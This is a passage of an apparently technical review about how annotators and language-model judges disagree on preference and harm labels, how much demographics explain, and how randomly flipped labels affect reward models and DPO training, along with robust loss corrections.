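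Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had done so at random, two or more responses would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts, close to the 79% observed. The result therefore shows that participants were willing to accept most responses, not that they agreed on which ones deserved it. The three responses were meant to be one in favour, one against and one balanced, but sometimes, especially on sensitive prompts, all three were cautious or hedged. This may have made it easier to accept several.

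The study did not ask participants to choose a favourite, so it cannot show how often people who choose differently would accept both responses. It does show that a forced choice would have hidden a lot of information. Ordinary preference data records the same 2–1 split whether all three annotators accept both answers or each side finds the other's choice unacceptable. The second case is a much more serious problem, because in the first a model trained to give either answer will satisfy everyone.

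### Models as annotators

Researchers can also use language models to investigate whether disagreement comes from the texts or the annotators. If annotators disagreed only because of random mistakes, models would disagree no more on the texts that divided annotators than on other texts.

Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models the same texts and instructions as the three human coders. In the seven studies where the humans agreed most, two random draws from the 13 models would give different labels 7.5% of the time on texts where the humans were unanimous, and 25.0% of the time on texts where they disagreed. In the other seven studies, the rates were 8.5% and 23.9%. A separate group of 165 crowdworkers also disagreed more on the texts the three coders had disagreed on.

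Random mistakes cannot produce this pattern, so part of the disagreement must come from the texts or the instructions. Not every disputed text is necessarily ambiguous, though, because models learn from human writing and may reproduce people's confusions as well as their differences of opinion. The result may also apply less well to matters of taste, such as length, because the task was to classify single passages rather than compare pairs of responses.

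Models often agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students and six models chose between responses to 300 Chinese prompts. The students agreed with one another 77% to 80% of the time, and the models 90% to 96%. One student agreed with the model DeepSeek V2.5 on 90% of pairs, but with the other two students on only 79% and 80%.

The models' agreement was high partly because Jin and colleagues showed each model the responses in both orders and averaged the scores. When Jha swapped the order of the responses in MultiPref pairs, three models reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of the pairs. A single label from one of those models would often have reflected only the order of the responses.

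Agreement between models doesn't make them correct either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model judging answers tends to mark a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. Adding more judges helps little if they share such mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 models on three language-inference tasks, and all 32 disagreed with the human reference label on 38 items in one task, 8 in another and 4 in the third. If the models' errors were independent, even one such item would be very unlikely, although some of the items may be very hard.

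Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much information repeated votes provide. For estimating an error rate, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The errors of their ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so ten votes were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate on a general benchmark, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On human-labelled safety data, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

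An "error" here is any disagreement with the reference label, which may itself be wrong. When it is, every model that answers correctly is counted as wrong, which raises the correlation between the models' errors. If three models were each right 91% of the time with independent errors, and 24% of the human safety labels were wrong, the models would have a measured accuracy of 71% and an error correlation of 0.60, matching the observed values. That much label noise is plausible, since the 66.53% agreement on safety in Dai and colleagues' study implies a flip rate of about 21% if errors are independent. But a majority vote of such models would match the human labels about 75% of the time, and the actual vote matched only 68%. The models therefore probably also share some mistakes, or some priorities that the human annotators did not have.

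A developer who replaces several annotators with one model may no longer see which comparisons are disputed. Zhang and colleagues tested a model judge that could call a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When people disagreed about whether an assistant should comply or refuse, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

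## How people differ in judging harm

In Anthropic's red-teaming task, people tried to make a model say something harmful and then rated their own success from 0 to 4. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) checked these ratings on 1,000 conversations. Half were attacks on a model prompted with examples of good behaviour, and half on a model trained with RLHF. Three reviewers from the freelancing site Upwork rated each attack on the same scale, so every conversation had four ratings, including the attacker's.

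Fleiss's kappa for the four ratings was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to two values, counting a 3 or 4 as a success. Fleiss's kappa counts a disagreement between 3 and 4 the same as one between 0 and 4, so merging them removed many small disagreements. Among the three reviewers alone, the two-value kappa was 0.55. Three of the six pairs of raters include the attacker, so kappa between attackers and reviewers must have been about 0.43. Attackers knew what they were trying to obtain, and some may have overrated their own success.

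Ganguli and colleagues call this poor to fair agreement, although both two-value kappas, 0.49 and 0.55, are moderate on the usual verbal scale. On a balanced choice between two responses, they would correspond to raw agreement of about 75% and 78%. People therefore agreed about harm roughly as well as OpenAI's annotators agreed about which response was better, even though they had no definition of harm. Some attacks, such as requests for instructions to make a bomb or a drug, also required expertise to judge that the reviewers may have lacked.

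*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., June 2026) also reported a kappa of 0.55, but for much harder material. Six students labelled prompts from WildGuardMix, an existing safety dataset, that the researchers' classifiers had rated between 35% and 65% likely to be harmful. Of these prompts, 225 had labels from more than one student. Anthropic's reviewers saw a random sample of attacks, which would have included many obvious successes and failures, so the equal kappas don't imply that the two groups were equally careful.

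The students' labels matched the original WildGuardMix labels on 72.5% of prompts. They changed 15.2% of all prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe, so they were stricter on some prompts and more lenient on others. They changed labels from safe to harmful more often for adversarial prompts (18.7%) than for ordinary ones (7.0%), which suggests that some disguised harmful requests had been mislabeled as safe. But a classifier trained on the new labels scored only slightly better on held-out data than one trained on the old labels (F1 of 0.811 against 0.800), which is weak evidence that the new labels are more accurate.

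Judgments of harm depend on the standard used as well as the people applying it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the criterion for harm can change the reported results for identical model outputs.

### Many annotators for each conversation

Three or four ratings per item cannot show whether the people who disagree have anything in common. Researchers at Google built the DICES dataset to find out (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). It contains safety judgments on 1,340 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For 990 of the conversations, 173 annotators in the United States and India provided the ratings, 60 to 70 for each conversation. The 123 annotators for the other 350 conversations all lived in the United States, and each of them rated every conversation.

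Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of men and women in the first pool. In the second, they aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. But after they excluded unreliable annotators, the second pool had 49 members of Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people.

The dataset's 2.5 million ratings are answers to individual questions. Annotators answered 16 or 24 safety questions about each conversation, on topics such as violence, bias, misinformation and political endorsements. They judged whole conversations about 115,000 times.

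The researchers counted a conversation as unsafe if an annotator answered "yes" to any safety question. This rule magnifies small differences between people. Someone who wrongly answers "yes" to each of 16 questions 1% of the time will mark about 15% of harmless conversations as unsafe. The rule may be one reason agreement was low. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.241 for the 350 conversations, though this includes the annotators whom Aroyo and colleagues excluded.

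Google's trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of annotators on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. Carelessness cannot explain this gap, because a majority vote of about 100 people cancels nearly all individual mistakes. The experts, who write the guidelines for such work, were applying a stricter standard than most of the annotators.

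### How large the group differences are

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed how the judgments of 252 DICES annotators differed by race, gender, age and education. In their opening example, a user writes "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators.

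The large gap is easy to understand given the history of lynching in the United States, but people within each group also disagreed. Two Black annotators drawn at random would agree about 56% of the time, two White annotators 52%, and a Black and a White annotator 45%. A developer who knew only an annotator's race would often guess the label wrong, even though the researchers chose this example to illustrate a racial difference.

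To look for differences across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues fitted a statistical model that places each annotator on a scale of strictness. It estimates both the gap between groups' averages and the spread of individuals within a group. The table combines the two into the chance that a random member of one group is stricter than a random member of another, where 50% means no difference. (The paper labels its estimates odds ratios, but the model is a probit, which assumes bell curves, and the conversion allows for this.)

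| Comparison | Chance that the first person is stricter | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian and White | 81% | 73–88% |
| Indigenous and White | 74% | 57–87% |
| Latine and White | 58% | 46–69% |
| Black and White | 54% | 42–66% |
| East Asian and White | 31% | 21–42% |
| Woman and man | 57% | 49–64% |

East Asian annotators were clearly more lenient than White annotators, and South Asian and Indigenous annotators were clearly stricter, though the Indigenous group had only ten members. The other three differences could be due to chance. In particular, Black and White annotators were about equally strict overall, so the gap on the lynching conversation reflects its subject and not a general tendency to call conversations unsafe.

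The South Asian result may have more to do with country than ethnicity, because many of these annotators presumably lived in India and the model has no term for where people lived. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) compared annotators in India and the United States on 306 of the conversations. Its estimates imply that a random annotator in India was stricter than a random one in the United States about 66% of the time.

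Homan and colleagues conclude that race matters mainly in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the conversation. For example, East Asian women were less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. But the table comes from their simpler model, which leaves out these combinations and still shows clear differences for three groups. Adding the combinations improved the model's predictions only slightly.

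The effect of age is less certain than Homan and colleagues suggest. They describe it as strong, but they report in one place that older people gave fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger people were more likely to answer "unsafe". In Saakyan and colleagues' analysis of the 306 conversations, the oldest group was clearly stricter than millennials. Until someone resolves the contradiction, developers shouldn't rely on either direction.

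### How much of the disagreement groups explain

Saakyan and colleagues searched for safety datasets that record annotators' demographics and country, and found only eight, including DICES and PRISM. Adding each annotator's age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to a model reduced the unexplained variation in strictness between annotators by about 5% on average. The reduction was 7.4% for the same 306 DICES conversations and 2.7% for PRISM.

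Knowing a person's cultural zone also had an effect of about 5%. These zones group countries by their residents' answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. In six of the eight datasets, cultural zone improved predictions even when the model already included demographics. The differences between groups are therefore real in most of these datasets, but most of the variation in strictness is between people in the same groups.

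Homan and colleagues found that demographics and collection phase together explain 28% of the variation in ratings, a much higher figure. It isn't comparable, because the last phase included more harmful conversations by design, so some of the 28% reflects differences between conversations rather than between raters.

One of the eight datasets comes from *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), in which annotators of different ages, genders and ethnicities rated the harmfulness of about 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about 22% of the variation in ratings came from differences between images and their topics, and 21% from some annotators being stricter than others. Demographics accounted for about a tenth of that 21%, or roughly 2% of the total variation.

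The remaining 57% was specific to one person's rating of one image. Part of it must be noise, such as a careless click, but it also includes stable views about particular subjects. For example, someone may be tolerant of violence but strict about racial stereotypes. Differences like the one over lynching also fall partly within the 57%, because they appear only on some items. The 2% therefore understates how much group membership can matter on a sensitive topic.

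Saakyan and colleagues also looked for items that only one group of countries would consider unsafe. They divided countries into four quadrants by whether their people lean towards traditional or secular values, and towards survival or self-expression. In most of the datasets they could test, about 10% of items were probably unsafe to the majority in exactly one quadrant, so a developer who left out annotators from that quadrant would have labelled them safe. With a stricter cut-off, the share fell to about 3%.

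Some of these items must have met the criterion by chance, because a quadrant needed only three ratings to count. If an item divided people evenly and their background made no difference, two groups of three would still meet the criterion 22% of the time. The DICES result is more convincing, since each conversation had about 50 usable ratings. Of the 130 conversations that only one country's majority considered unsafe, the Indian majority considered 107 unsafe and the American majority 23, a less even split than chance would have produced.

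### Error and misreading can also differ by group

Random slips that everyone made equally often would not produce consistent differences between groups, so such differences are evidence that disagreement has at least one other source. They don't prove that the groups have different values, because some groups may be more careless or may understand the question differently.

Careless annotators can look stricter than careful ones with the same views. If 10% of replies are unsafe, a group that judges every reply carefully will flag 10%, while a group that picks "safe" or "unsafe" at random on a fifth of the replies will flag about 18%. Aroyo and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding 19 of the 123 annotators who rated the 350 conversations, for instance because they worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. They excluded 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women.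 If less obvious carelessness was also more common among the men, it could have affected the comparison between men and women.

Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from annotator error, poor task design and low-quality items. In their data, Latine annotators agreed with one another most by a measure of inter-rater reliability, but White annotators did by the share who chose the most popular answer.

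Misreading the instructions is harder to detect than carelessness because excluding careless annotators does not remove it. Oesterling and colleagues found that some DICES annotators had flagged conversations for what the user said, when they should have judged only the chatbot's reply. If one group makes this mistake more often, it will look more sensitive to harm than it is.

*Whose View of Safety?* shows how much harm ratings can depend on the question annotators are asked. Annotators rated each image twice from 0 to 4, once for how harmful it was to them and once for how harmful it would be to others.

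| Average rating | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black annotators | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| White annotators | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Both gaps shrank by more than half when annotators were asked about other people instead of themselves. The difference between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09, and the difference between Black and White annotators fell from 0.43 to 0.20. Men and White annotators seem to have recognised that some images would bother other people more than themselves. If a survey asked only whether an image was harmful, some people might answer for themselves and others for the public, and the results would mix differences in how people experience the image with differences in how they interpret the question.

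Developers can use annotators' ratings of harm to themselves to see who is affected, and their ratings of harm to others as something closer to a shared standard. *Just a strange pic* (2025), which compares the two kinds of rating for image safety, found that the gap between them was much smaller among Black annotators.

### People rating their own conversations

The PRISM dataset covers many more people than DICES, but almost none of them rated the same replies. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, who held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored 68,371 replies. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalised training, the participants included 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity.

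Before talking to the models, participants described their own values and wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. PRISM links this profile to every score a person gave, so researchers can check whether people who say they value factual accuracy, for example, also give higher scores to accurate responses. Kirk and colleagues also steered participants towards value-laden and controversial subjects, where they expected disagreement.

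The main limitation is that participants in PRISM scored only their own conversations. If people in one country gave lower safety scores, they might have had stricter standards, or they might have asked about more dangerous subjects and received worse replies. The data cannot fully separate these two explanations. This may be one reason why demographics explained so little in PRISM, since differences in what people asked could have hidden differences in how they judged. Because participants did not score each other's conversations, PRISM also has no general rate of agreement between annotators to compare with the kappas for red-teaming.

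### What predicts a person's harm ratings

For PluriHarms, Li and colleagues instead had all 100 participants rate the same 150 prompts. This made it possible to compare people's judgments of identical text, and each person gave enough ratings to show their individual tendencies. The participants, who all lived in the United States, also completed questionnaires on their politics, moral values, empathy and online experience.

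Features of the prompts explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. Prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime scored higher. Prompts involving psychological or social harm scored relatively low after controlling for their other features. People seem to have given more weight to immediate, physical dangers than to diffuse ones. The researchers used language models to identify the features, so errors in that step could have affected the results.

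Participants' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often gave higher ratings. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ratings. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not predict ratings by themselves, although race and sexual orientation slightly changed how much weight people gave to harm to children.

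Even these small effects are less certain than the paper suggests. Its model of traits treats the 15,000 ratings as independent evidence of how traits affect judgment, but they came from only 100 people. A single unusually strict participant who used social media heavily would contribute 150 ratings linking heavy use to strictness. Among 100 people, ten traits with no real influence would be expected to "explain" about a tenth of the differences in average rating by chance.

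Li and colleagues argue that the 2.3% is small partly because most of the variation is between prompts. That is true, but the choice of prompts also affects how much people disagree. They deliberately took 64% of the PluriHarms prompts from the middle three of 11 levels of harm, and only 2% from the two extremes. Disagreement was higher at intermediate and moderately high levels, so a developer who used PluriHarms to estimate how often people would differ over ordinary requests would get far too high a figure. The same is true of the students' borderline prompts and of DICES, where every conversation began as an attempt to provoke the chatbot.

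A person's past ratings predicted their judgments of harm much better than demographic traits did. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ratings of 100 prompts as examples and asked it to predict a person's ratings of the other 50. Without examples, its predictions were off by 26.3 points out of 100. Giving it the group's average ratings reduced the error only to 25.4 points, while giving it the person's own ratings reduced the error to 19.6. A short written summary of the person's values reduced it to 23.3.

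This improvement is strong evidence that some of the disagreement was stable, because random slips on 100 prompts could not help a model predict the same person's slips on another 50. Some of the improvement may come from learning how each person uses the scale, so it doesn't show that people had different values. A fairer test would compare the personalized predictions with predictions that adjust only for each person's average rating and use of the scale.

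Predicting a whole group's views seems harder. Saakyan and colleagues trained or prompted four language models to predict which cultural quadrants would consider an item unsafe. Only one text dataset in the test had ratings from all four quadrants, and on it the models did not consistently do better than labeling every item unsafe.

Nobody knows how much further personalization could reduce the 19.6-point error. Some of that error must be noise, since the reanalysis by Ghafouri and colleagues found that people sometimes gave very different scores to nearly equivalent prompts. PluriHarms has only one rating from each person for each prompt, so it cannot show how consistently people would rate the same prompt twice.

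## Training on deliberately flipped labels

Nobody knows how many labels in a real preference dataset are wrong, but researchers can add errors by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a known share of comparisons. Training on the altered data shows how a given flip rate affects a model, at least when the errors are random.

### What random flips do in theory

Suppose annotators prefer response A with probability p, and someone then flips each label with probability ε, whatever its content. The recorded label favours A with probability

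p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Flipping labels at a rate ε multiplies every preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε. While ε is below one half, the better response in each pair keeps its lead, but the lead shrinks. A two-point lead in score, which corresponds to an 88% preference, falls to 1.15 points at a flip rate of 16%, 0.63 at 30% and 0.31 at 40%.

Large leads shrink proportionally more than small ones. If A leads B by two points and B leads C by two, flipping 30% of labels reduces each lead to 0.63 points. A's four-point lead over C falls to 0.81 points, which is less than the 1.26 points the two reduced leads add up to. No single set of scores can reproduce all three gaps, so the reward model can only fit them approximately.

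With limited data, the smaller leads are also harder to detect. A flip rate of ε multiplies the signal by 1 − 2ε but leaves the random variation in the labels about the same, so the number of comparisons needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)². At a flip rate of 16%, the rate InstructGPT's agreement figure implies if errors are independent, about 2.2 times as many comparisons are needed. The multiple rises to 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. The formula is accurate for close pairs but underestimates the number needed for clear ones. If 88% of annotators prefer one response, estimating that share equally well with 30% flips takes about 13.5 times as many labels.

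Randomly flipping labels in a dataset that already contains errors corrects some of those errors, so the final error rate is lower than the sum of the original error rate and the flip rate. If 16% of labels are wrong and a researcher flips a random 20%, about 30% end up wrong.

More data doesn't correct errors that are all in the same direction. Suppose a short answer deserves to score one point higher than a longer one, but annotators give the longer answer an extra 1.5 points for length alone. The reward model will learn to score the longer answer half a point higher, and a larger dataset will only make that estimate more precise.

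*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* shows such a bias in language models used as judges. The researchers took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword the items without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. The judges tended to prefer the padded answer, though GPT-4 did so much less often than the others. This preference is clearly a mistake because the extra text only repeated the original, whereas an annotator who prefers a longer answer for its extra detail may not be making a mistake.

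### One label on many items or several on fewer

The sample-size formula also helps a developer decide how to spend a labelling budget. A majority vote of three annotators lowers the flip rate from 16% to about 7% but triples the number of labels per comparison. The table shows how many labels the developer needs for each label that would be needed if annotators made no errors.

| Flip rate of a single label | One label per comparison | Majority of three |
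|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| 40% | 25 | 34 |

Single labels are more efficient than majority votes of three at every flip rate, because a majority vote discards the difference between a 2–1 split and a unanimous vote. When labels are very noisy, three labels combined by majority vote are worth about 2.25 single labels.

This calculation assumes that new comparisons cost nothing to prepare. At a flip rate of 16%, collecting three labels per comparison becomes the better choice if preparing a comparison costs more than about 2.3 times as much as labelling it once. At 30%, it becomes the better choice once preparation costs about as much as one label. Generating two more responses with a model is usually cheap, but prompts written by experts may not be.

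A developer also needs some repeated labels to estimate how noisy the data is. OpenAI's summarisation team collected one label for most comparisons and used a shared pool to measure agreement, which is a sensible compromise. Repeated labels are useful in test sets too, because wrong test labels make a good model look worse than it is.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. The datasets were HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data; SafeRLHF, a safety dataset; UltraFeedback, which was labelled by language models; and LMSYS, which contains votes by users of the Chatbot Arena website. The table shows each model's accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, as a share of its peak accuracy.

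| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat version, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that all four datasets are extremely robust to noise. But a model that guesses is right half the time, which is already 77% of a peak accuracy of 65%. With flipped labels, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept 78.9% of its peak accuracy on HH-RLHF. The paper shows peak accuracies only in graphs, but if this model peaked at 65%, flipping the labels reduced its accuracy to 51%. Meta's reward model reached 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. If the Llama 2 model peaked at that level, its accuracy fell to 57%, and it lost more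 than two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

The smaller models' higher percentages may partly reflect their lower peak accuracy. A model that peaks at 60% accuracy can keep 83% of it by guessing. The chat version of Llama 2 had an advantage on HH-RLHF because Meta had already trained it on part of that dataset.

The claim of robustness is much stronger for UltraFeedback and LMSYS, where every model kept at least 92.4% of its peak accuracy. Any model with a peak of at least 65% therefore kept two-thirds or more of its advantage over guessing.

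These results also allow a rough test of the sample-size formula, which predicts that flipping 30% of labels does as much damage as discarding 84% of the data. Shen and colleagues found that 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of full accuracy, depending on the model. The formula therefore predicts a loss of around 5% on that dataset, but the actual losses were 7% to 21%. One likely reason is that a large model can memorise individual labels, including wrong ones, whereas the formula assumes it learns only the overall pattern.

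As the flip rate rose, the models' predicted probabilities moved closer to 50%. This is expected in theory, because flipping 30% of labels turns even a unanimous preference into a 70% one. The UltraFeedback model's calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The model had become less overconfident, but it didn't necessarily judge responses better, since a model that predicts 50% every time has a calibration error of zero.

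### What happens to the trained assistant

Developers care about reward models mainly because these models shape the assistant. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured the effect of noise on the assistant itself. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss, but a response's score depends on how much more likely the assistant is to write it than the starting model was.

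The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter model wrote pairs of summaries or chat replies, and the reward model chose the better one in each pair. The researchers then flipped between 5% and 50% of these labels and trained the smaller model on them. They measured how often the trained model's responses beat those of the starting model, as scored by the reward model.

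When the flip rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The abstract mentions only the 30-point drop, which can make training look much more fragile than it was at moderate noise levels. The win rate stayed above 50% with 45% of labels wrong and fell below 50% only when the labels were completely random.

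The sample-size formula predicts a curve of this shape. Raising the flip rate from 20% to 30% multiplies the data needed by 2.25, and raising it from 30% to 40% multiplies it by 4. At 50%, no amount of data is enough. But these flip rates don't apply directly to human data, because the 11-billion-parameter model's labels never contradicted each other, so the experiment began with cleaner labels than people would give.

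An assistant can get worse even when its reward model loses little accuracy. One reason is that accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on the size of the gap. When training balances the reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model, smaller gaps give the penalty more influence, so the assistant improves less. A developer can partly compensate by weakening the penalty.

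A more serious reason is that training searches for the highest-scoring responses, and some responses score highly only because of errors in the reward model. An accuracy test on ordinary pairs contains few such responses. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect experimentally in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. A language model wrote 20 responses to each prompt, a reward model selected the one it scored highest, and GPT-5 compared that response with the language model's default response.

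With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the chosen response won 63.4% of the time. The win rate fell to 55.5% when the researchers flipped 20% of the labels and to 43.9% when they flipped 40%. If flipping labels had only shrunk the gaps between scores, the same one of the 20 responses would still have come first, so the reward model must have ranked them less well. The win rate fell less with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, from 80.0% to 78.3% and then to 69.7%.

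### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If a developer knows the flip rate, they can design a loss that gives the right answer on average. Let L(w,l) be the usual loss when w is the chosen response and l the rejected one, and let L̃ be the corrected loss. Averaged over possible flips, L̃ should equal the loss on the correct label, whichever response is better:

(1 − ε)L̃(w,l) + εL̃(l,w) = L(w,l)

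(1 − ε)L̃(l,w) + εL̃(w,l) = L(l,w).

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

L̃(w,l) = [(1 − ε)L(w,l) − εL(l,w)] / (1 − 2ε).

At a flip rate of 30%, the corrected loss is 1.75 times the ordinary loss minus 0.75 times the loss for the opposite label. The subtraction cancels the average effect of the flips. *Provably Robust DPO*, by Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, introduces rDPO, a version of DPO that is robust to random flips. *CleanRM*, by Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), derives a more general formula for labels on single responses, where annotators may wrongly reject good responses more often than they wrongly accept bad ones.

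The correction restores the size of the gaps but does not recover lost information. It makes each label's influence 1/(1 − 2ε) times as variable, so the developer still needs more data. It also creates a problem for a model that can memorise. The correction subtracts the loss for the opposite label, which exceeds the ordinary loss by exactly the score gap, so it rewards ever wider gaps. On a comparison with only one label, the corrected loss has no minimum.

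Wang and colleagues instead adjust the model's prediction before comparing it with the label. With Δ as the chosen response's lead in score, their loss is, apart from a constant,

−log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)].

With ε set to 30%, a label that contradicts a two-point lead produces a gradient of only 0.12, compared with 0.88 under the ordinary loss. Once a label contradicts the model strongly enough, further disagreement reduces its influence. This limits the damage from wrong labels but also makes it harder for correct labels to fix the model's confident errors.

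Wang and colleagues tested several methods on Anthropic's helpfulness data and on summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often the trained 3-billion-parameter Llama model beat its starting version. The flip rates exclude errors already in the data.

| Method | Helpfulness, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | Summaries, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
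| IPO, which aims for a fixed gap | 85.6% | 89.3% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 80.3% | 69.3% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.5% | 77.3% |
| Dr.DPO, which reweights pairs | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| UDPO, the new method | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

The robust methods lost much less performance than DPO when the researchers flipped 40% of the labels. But IPO, which has no correction for flips, beat DPO by 14 points on summaries before the researchers flipped any labels, so some of the robust methods' advantage may come from preventing overfitting in general. The corrected loss also helped much less with separate reward models. For the Llama model, it raised the average win rate only from 75.5% to 75.7%, while the new loss raised it to 79.4%.

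*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights each token in a response separately, since a rejected answer may be mostly sound. On Anthropic's data, raising the share of flipped labels from 20% to 40% lowered the method's win rate from 68.5% to 65.9% and DPO's from 59.3% to 53.4%.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) reports a very different result for rDPO. It won 49.4% of comparisons against a DPO model trained on unflipped labels when 5% of its own training labels were flipped, and only 26.9% when 30% were flipped. The paper's own method won 66.9% and 61.9%. The test had only 80 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, but rDPO's decline is too large to attribute to chance. Cho and colleagues used one fixed set of training settings, whereas Wang and colleagues tuned every method. Cho and colleagues also cite a different paper for rDPO in their list of baselines,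 so they may have tested another method with the same abbreviation.

In practice, developers don't know the flip rate. Pan and colleagues note in *CleanRM* that it generally can't be estimated from noisy labels alone, so their method also uses a small set of trusted labels. They added noise that varied from item to item and measured R², the share of variation in the correct labels that a model predicted. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, R² was −0.187 with no correction, 0.100 with one flip rate for all items, and 0.343 with a separate estimate for each. This test favours separate estimates because the noise was designed to vary, but it shows how badly a single rate can perform when the true rate differs between items.

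*CleanRM* also contradicts Wang and colleagues on which correction is better. Adjusting the prediction, which is mathematically the same idea as Wang and colleagues' loss, gave an R² of only 0.232. The two papers used different kinds of labels and models, and in all four of these 2026 papers the researchers' own method came out best overall. The evidence that some robust methods help with random flips is good, but it doesn't yet show which method is best.

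### Estimating the noise already present

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a program called Cleanlab to look for label errors in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Share of labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.09% |
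| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP, pairs of Reddit replies | People | 47.77% |

Cleanlab normally uses predictions from a model that was not trained on the label in question. A researcher trains the model on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest, and repeats this with different parts until every item has a prediction. An item becomes a candidate for flagging if the model gives a different label a higher probability than it gives that label, on average, for items that already have it. For example, if the model gives responses labelled "good" an average probability of 55% of being good, a response labelled "bad" is a candidate if the model gives it a 56% probability of being good.

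So the program detects disagreement between a label and a model, but it does not identify the cause. The annotator may have clicked the wrong button or sincerely held a minority view, or the label may be correct and the model too weak to predict it.

The two highest figures cannot be rates of random error. If 39% of HH-RLHF labels were random flips, no model could match more than 61% of them, yet Meta's reward model matched 72.0% of Anthropic's helpfulness labels. For SHP, the limit would be 52%, but Gao and colleagues cite a reward model that matched 73.7% of SHP's labels. Error rates could be as high as Cleanlab's only if many errors followed a pattern that models also learn.

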